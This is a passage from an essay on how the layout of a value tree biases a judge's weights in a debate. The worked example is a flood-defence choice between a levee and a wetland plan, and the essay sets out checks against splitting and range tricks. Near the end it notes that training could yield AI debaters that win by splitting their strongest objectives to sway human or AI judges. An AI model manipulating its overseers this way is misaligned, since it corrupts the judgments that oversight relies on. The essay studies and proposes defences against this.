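| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Two high | 0.49 | 0.45 |

On the full rent scale, the gap between the low and high groups is about €56. For rent, the groups given opposite suggestions or no suggestion answered between those two extremes. Sun and colleagues conclude that all three approaches reduced the bias for both attributes, but the evidence for distance is weaker. There, the two counter-anchored groups answered like the low group, so the high suggestion had no visible effect, and the overall difference between the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

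Complicated questions also have drawbacks. Of the 404 people who completed the questionnaire, the researchers excluded 84 for giving values outside the range or the same value for all three points on the curve. Sun and colleagues add that repeated counter-anchors can tire people, and that an implausible one can make them overcorrect.

Counter-anchoring could even backfire in a debate about ranges. In the earlier example, the wetland's debater stretches the cost scale by mentioning a $300 million tunnel, which reduces the gap between the two plans' cost scores from 0.4 to 0.2. If the levee's debater replies with a $20 million repair job, the judge may now think of a scale from $300 million to $20 million, which shrinks the gap further, to 0.14. If the judge keeps cost's weight at 0.5, the wetland plan's lead grows from 0.05 (0.69 to 0.64) after the tunnel alone to 0.08 (0.59 to 0.51). The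 levee's debater would do better to point out that the two plans' costs still differ by $40 million.

### Setting weights before the debate

One proposal is for the judge to set weights and ranges before the debate starts. This makes a reframing harder to carry out, though it doesn't detect one. If the judge has already given habitat a weight of 0.20, the upper river, lower river, lake shore and estuary have to share that weight.

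The judge must fix the ranges together with the weights. A judge who promises to keep habitat's weight at 0.20 and then accepts the shorter habitat scale has ruled out the correction that the new scale requires. Committing to exchange rates, such as $100,000 a hectare and $60,000 a home, would be safer because these rates stay the same on any scale.

The main drawback of setting weights early is that it can prevent the judge from learning from the debate. The students in Bond and colleagues' study overlooked many objectives that they later recognised as relevant. A judge who commits to weights before the debate might have to ignore a good reminder about the estuary. The rules could allow the judge to revise a weight after naming the fact or consideration that justified the change. This would leave a record for the opponent to question, though a judge can sincerely give a reason that isn't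 what caused the change.

Setting weights early also gives power to whoever writes the first list. The table shows four lists that the judge might receive before the debate. In every list, the true weights are 0.50 for cost, 0.30 for homes and 0.20 for habitat, and the judge's weights shift a fifth of the way towards equality within each group of items. In the second and third lists, the judge first weights two headings and then divides each heading's weight among the items under it.

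| First list | Cost | Homes | Habitat | Levee | Wetland plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, homes, habitat | 0.467 | 0.307 | 0.227 | 0.572 | 0.552 |
| "Cost" and "benefits" (homes, habitat) | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.210 | 0.587 | 0.542 |
| "Town" (cost, homes) and "nature" (habitat) | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| Cost, homes, river habitat, other habitat | 0.450 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

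The wetland plan wins with two of these lists before either debater has spoken. In the third list, habitat gains weight because it is alone under its heading. This matches the asymmetry bias that Marttunen and colleagues found in hierarchical weighting, so hiding the parts replaces one distortion with another. They also warn that comparisons near the top of a tree are harder to make and more prone to range insensitivity.

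A neutral author would help, but neutrality is hard to guarantee. Hämäläinen notes in *Behavioural issues in environmental modelling* that behavioural problems can come from the modeller as well as the social process around the model. Hämäläinen and Alaja recommend balanced structures to remedy splitting, but "town" and "nature" also look balanced. A developer could ask someone who has not seen the plans to write the list. That person couldn't deliberately favour the wetland, but could still produce the third list by accident.

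### Merging the parts and asking again

Pöyhönen proposes that analysts look for errors throughout the weighting, for example by asking what happens if they divide an attribute. The analyst would then ask the decision-maker to explain any inconsistency. In a debate, the opponent could ask the judge to do the same check in reverse by weighting the list again with the parts merged.

A judge might give the four habitats a total weight of 0.293 and then give habitat 0.227 as a single item. These answers differ by 0.067, so they can't both be right unless the judge's values or knowledge have changed. We need a model of the error only to decide how to correct the weights.

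*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* assumes that judges anchor on equal shares. The two answers here are the same as in the earlier calculation with the simplified formula, which gave a λ of 0.2 and an underlying weight of 0.20.

The same calculation corrects the other weights. On the split list, cost had 0.433 and homes 0.273, each including an equal share of 0.2/6 = 0.033. Subtracting that share and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.50 and 0.30. With the corrected weights, the levee wins again by 0.59 to 0.54.

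The correction magnifies small errors in the judge's answers. If the judge had given the merged habitat 0.25 instead of 0.227, λ would be 0.13 and the underlying weight 0.24. That change of 0.023 in one answer would have moved the estimate by almost 0.04. A person's answer to the same question could easily vary by 0.023 from one day to another.

For this reason, a single judge's answers usually can't show that the layout caused the change. Suppose the judge's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.067 could easily arise by chance.

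Two randomly assigned groups give a clearer result, and nobody in them sees both lists. If judges' weights for habitat have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is an assumption, the number of judges needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.067² ≈ 80

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The check therefore needs about 160 judges in total.

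A smaller split can be much harder to detect and still change the verdict. Dividing habitat into only marsh and woodland raises its weight from 0.227 to 0.26, which is enough for the wetland plan to win. But the gap is half as large as with the four-part split, so each group needs about 320 judges instead of 80. Comparing verdicts instead of weights also takes more judges when the verdict is a choice between two plans. If the four-part split raised the wetland plan's share of the votes from 43 to 60 per cent, each group would need about 130 judges.

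Having the same judges weight both lists would reduce the number needed. If their two answers had a correlation of 0.5, about 40 judges would be enough for the four-part split. But they might remember their first answer and adjust the second to match it.

The check is easier with AI judges because a developer can show each version to a copy that hasn't seen the other. If answers varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about ten runs of each version would reveal a gap of 0.067. The result would apply only to that model and wording, and it wouldn't show which answer was better.

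### Separating the reminder from the layout

The merging formula also removes any weight that the judge added after being reminded of the estuary, even though that change may reflect learning rather than error. The check should therefore give every judge the same information and change only the number of lines.

After hearing the whole debate, one group of judges would weight "habitat (upper river, lower river, lake shore and estuary)" as a single item, and another would weight the four places separately. Suppose earlier judges had given plain "habitat" a weight of 0.227, the first group gives the longer label 0.26, and the second group's four weights add up to 0.293. The longer label would then account for half the total increase, and splitting the item into four would account for the other half.

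Applying the formula to the remaining gap of 0.033 gives a λ of 0.1 and an underlying weight of about 0.25. If cost and homes kept their ratio of five to three, the levee would still win, but by less than 0.01. The simpler merging check would have put the underlying weight at 0.20, which would have made the levee's lead look much safer.

Even this version can fail, because four names in brackets may influence the judge as much as four lines do. The groups would then agree even though both had given habitat too much weight. An average gap near zero also doesn't show that nobody reacted to the split, since some people lower an objective's weight when it is split, and their decreases may cancel out other people's increases.

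### Turning weights into prices

A judge may not know whether 0.29 is a reasonable weight for habitat, but can think about whether the town should pay $169,000 to save a hectare. The next table shows how different tactics change the implied prices of a hectare and a home. The second and third rows use the judge with a λ of 0.2. The last two assume a judge who starts from the true weights and doesn't adjust them when a scale changes.

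| Situation | Price of a hectare | Price of a home |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Pull towards equal weights, nothing split | $121,000 | $66,000 |
| The same judge, habitat in four parts | $169,000 | $63,000 |
| Habitat scale shortened to 240 hectares | $167,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost scale doubled to $200 million | $200,000 | $120,000 |

Both kinds of reframing show up in the prices, and how the prices change is a clue to which one occurred. Splitting habitat or shortening its scale mainly raises the price of a hectare. Widening the cost scale raises both prices by the same factor, because each dollar counts for less.

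The verdict also becomes easier to discuss. If a home is worth $60,000, the wetland plan's extra 100 homes are worth $6 million, so the plans tie if its extra 240 hectares are worth the other $34 million, or about $142,000 each. To win, the wetland plan's debater must defend a higher value per hectare, which the opponent can challenge with evidence of what the town has paid to protect similar land.

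Marttunen and colleagues describe a stakeholder in a wind-farm study by Polatidis and Morales who gave seven times as much weight to a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, as to a €117 million difference in investment costs. On linear scales, that makes a point of acceptance worth €819 million. The stakeholder might have defended that figure, but someone who saw only the weights would have had little reason to ask about it.

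To test for range insensitivity, the judge can set weights on both the 400-hectare and the 240-hectare scales and convert each set into a price. The prices should match, but they will often differ because even swing and trade-off weights usually adjust too little when the range changes. At the RSI of 0.62 that Monat reports for swing weighting, the price rises from $100,000 to $125,000. The levee wins at both prices, so this inconsistency doesn't affect the verdict. If one price were below $142,000 and the other above it, the judge would have a reason to withhold the verdict.

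The prices can legitimately differ if the value of another hectare of habitat depends on how many there already are. The first 80 hectares might keep a rare bird alive, while the last 80 add to a population that is already secure. Both scales should therefore refer to the same change, from the levee's 80 hectares to the wetland plan's 320. Asking for the average price of a hectare over the whole scale could make a consistent judge look inconsistent.

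The wording of a question can also influence the weights people give. In their trade-off study, Sun and colleagues asked 336 people to weight three attributes of an apartment by comparing them with a reference attribute. The weights changed significantly depending on whether the reference was the most or the least important attribute. A method that used both references reduced the bias.

A debate could use a similar cross-check. If a judge values a home at $60,000 and a hectare at $100,000, three hectares should be worth as much as five homes. Asking the judge to compare hectares with homes directly would test this without mentioning money. The extra question takes time, and someone still has to decide which answer to trust if the answers conflict.

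Some judges may refuse to put a price on habitat. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that such protected values, which people won't trade against money, may help explain the high weights on environmental objectives in their field cases. A price check would show that the additive model doesn't describe how these judges want to choose, but it would not correct them.

A price can also seem reasonable when the attribute being priced is a poor measure of the objective. Marttunen and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Fischer and colleagues in which people gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness it stood for. Similarly, a judge may approve $100,000 a hectare without knowing how many hectares a species needs.

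Marttunen and colleagues also suggest leaving cost out of the weighting and plotting each plan's benefits against its cost. In the flood example, the judge would weight only homes and habitat and then decide whether the wetland plan's extra benefits are worth $40 million. The judge would see the dollar difference directly, and stretching the cost scale could not change the plans' scores. Splitting habitat would still increase the wetland plan's lead in benefits, from 0.31 to 0.34 when λ is 0.2.

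### Letting the opponent write another list

The opponent could also propose a rival breakdown. The judge would weight each side's list separately, because combining the lists would reduce the weight of homes, as in the earlier example.

With λ = 0.2, the wetland side's list splits habitat into four parts, and the wetland plan wins 0.572 to 0.542. The levee side's list splits cost into four parts, and the levee wins 0.602 to 0.532. The facts are the same, so the choice of list determines the verdict. This check needs only one judge, and the opponent has a strong incentive to find an alternative list that reveals the effect. However, it requires a second round of weighting, and the judge may remember the first.

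The weakness of this check is that the losing side can use it to create unwarranted doubt. At this λ, a four-part split can overturn a true lead of up to about 0.09, so most debaters who are slightly behind could write a list on which they win. If a changed verdict cancelled the result, the losing side would have good reason to propose the list most biased in its favor.

One safeguard would be to choose the alternative lists before the debate, or to have a third party write them under fixed rules. The parts should not overlap, and both disputed objectives should be described in similar detail. This would make it harder to manufacture doubt, but it again gives power to whoever writes the rules. The opponent could still offer a rival list as an argument, but it would not automatically cancel the verdict.

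### Giving judges different lists at random

Randomly assigning judges to different presentations avoids the memory problem. Some judges would see habitat as a single objective and others would see it split, but all would hear the same factual claims. A consistent difference between the groups' verdicts would show that the presentation affected them.

The position of the items should vary as well. In a study of a related effect in choices between risky options, *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) displayed the possible outcomes in a table and split one event into parts. The first split made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in that event, and each further split added less. They argue that the effect depends on the parts' position as well as their number.

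This design was used to study risky choices rather than value weights, but it is easy to adapt. A developer could divide 160 judges evenly among four lists, with habitat either whole or split and placed either first or last. Comparing the 80 judges who saw a split list with the 80 who didn't would still give enough power to detect a weight difference of 0.067. The developer could also use the same judges to test the effect of position. Testing whether splitting matters more when the parts come first would require a larger sample.

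Nobody could convene 160 judges to test every question, because AI debate is supposed to make good use of scarce human attention. Developers could instead run the test on a random sample of debates. This wouldn't correct the other verdicts, but it would show whether training was producing debaters that won by dividing their strongest objectives. AI judges could repeat the test on every debate, although they might all make the same error, which the comparison couldn't reveal.

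### What to do when the verdict flips

The judge or developer should report the results under each list as well as the final winner. The town learns much more from "The levee wins when habitat is one item, and the wetland plan wins when it is split into four" than from a score of 0.572 to 0.542. But a change in the winner doesn't by itself prove manipulation, because the plans may just be close or the judge may have learned something.

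Pöyhönen describes preference programming, a way of continuing from such a disagreement. People give their weights as intervals instead of single numbers, then narrow the intervals until one option comes out ahead. When she and Hämäläinen tested it with groups, it helped stimulate and structure the discussion, but they were not testing it as a remedy for splitting.

In the flood example, the merged and split lists could set the ends of an interval for habitat's weight, from 0.227 to 0.293. If the weights for cost and homes stay in a ratio of five to three, the verdict changes when habitat's weight is just over 0.26. The judge would have to decide which part of the interval is right, preferably by considering whether 240 more hectares and 100 more homes are worth $40 million. If the judge can't decide, the debate has established the facts but not which plan the town should choose.
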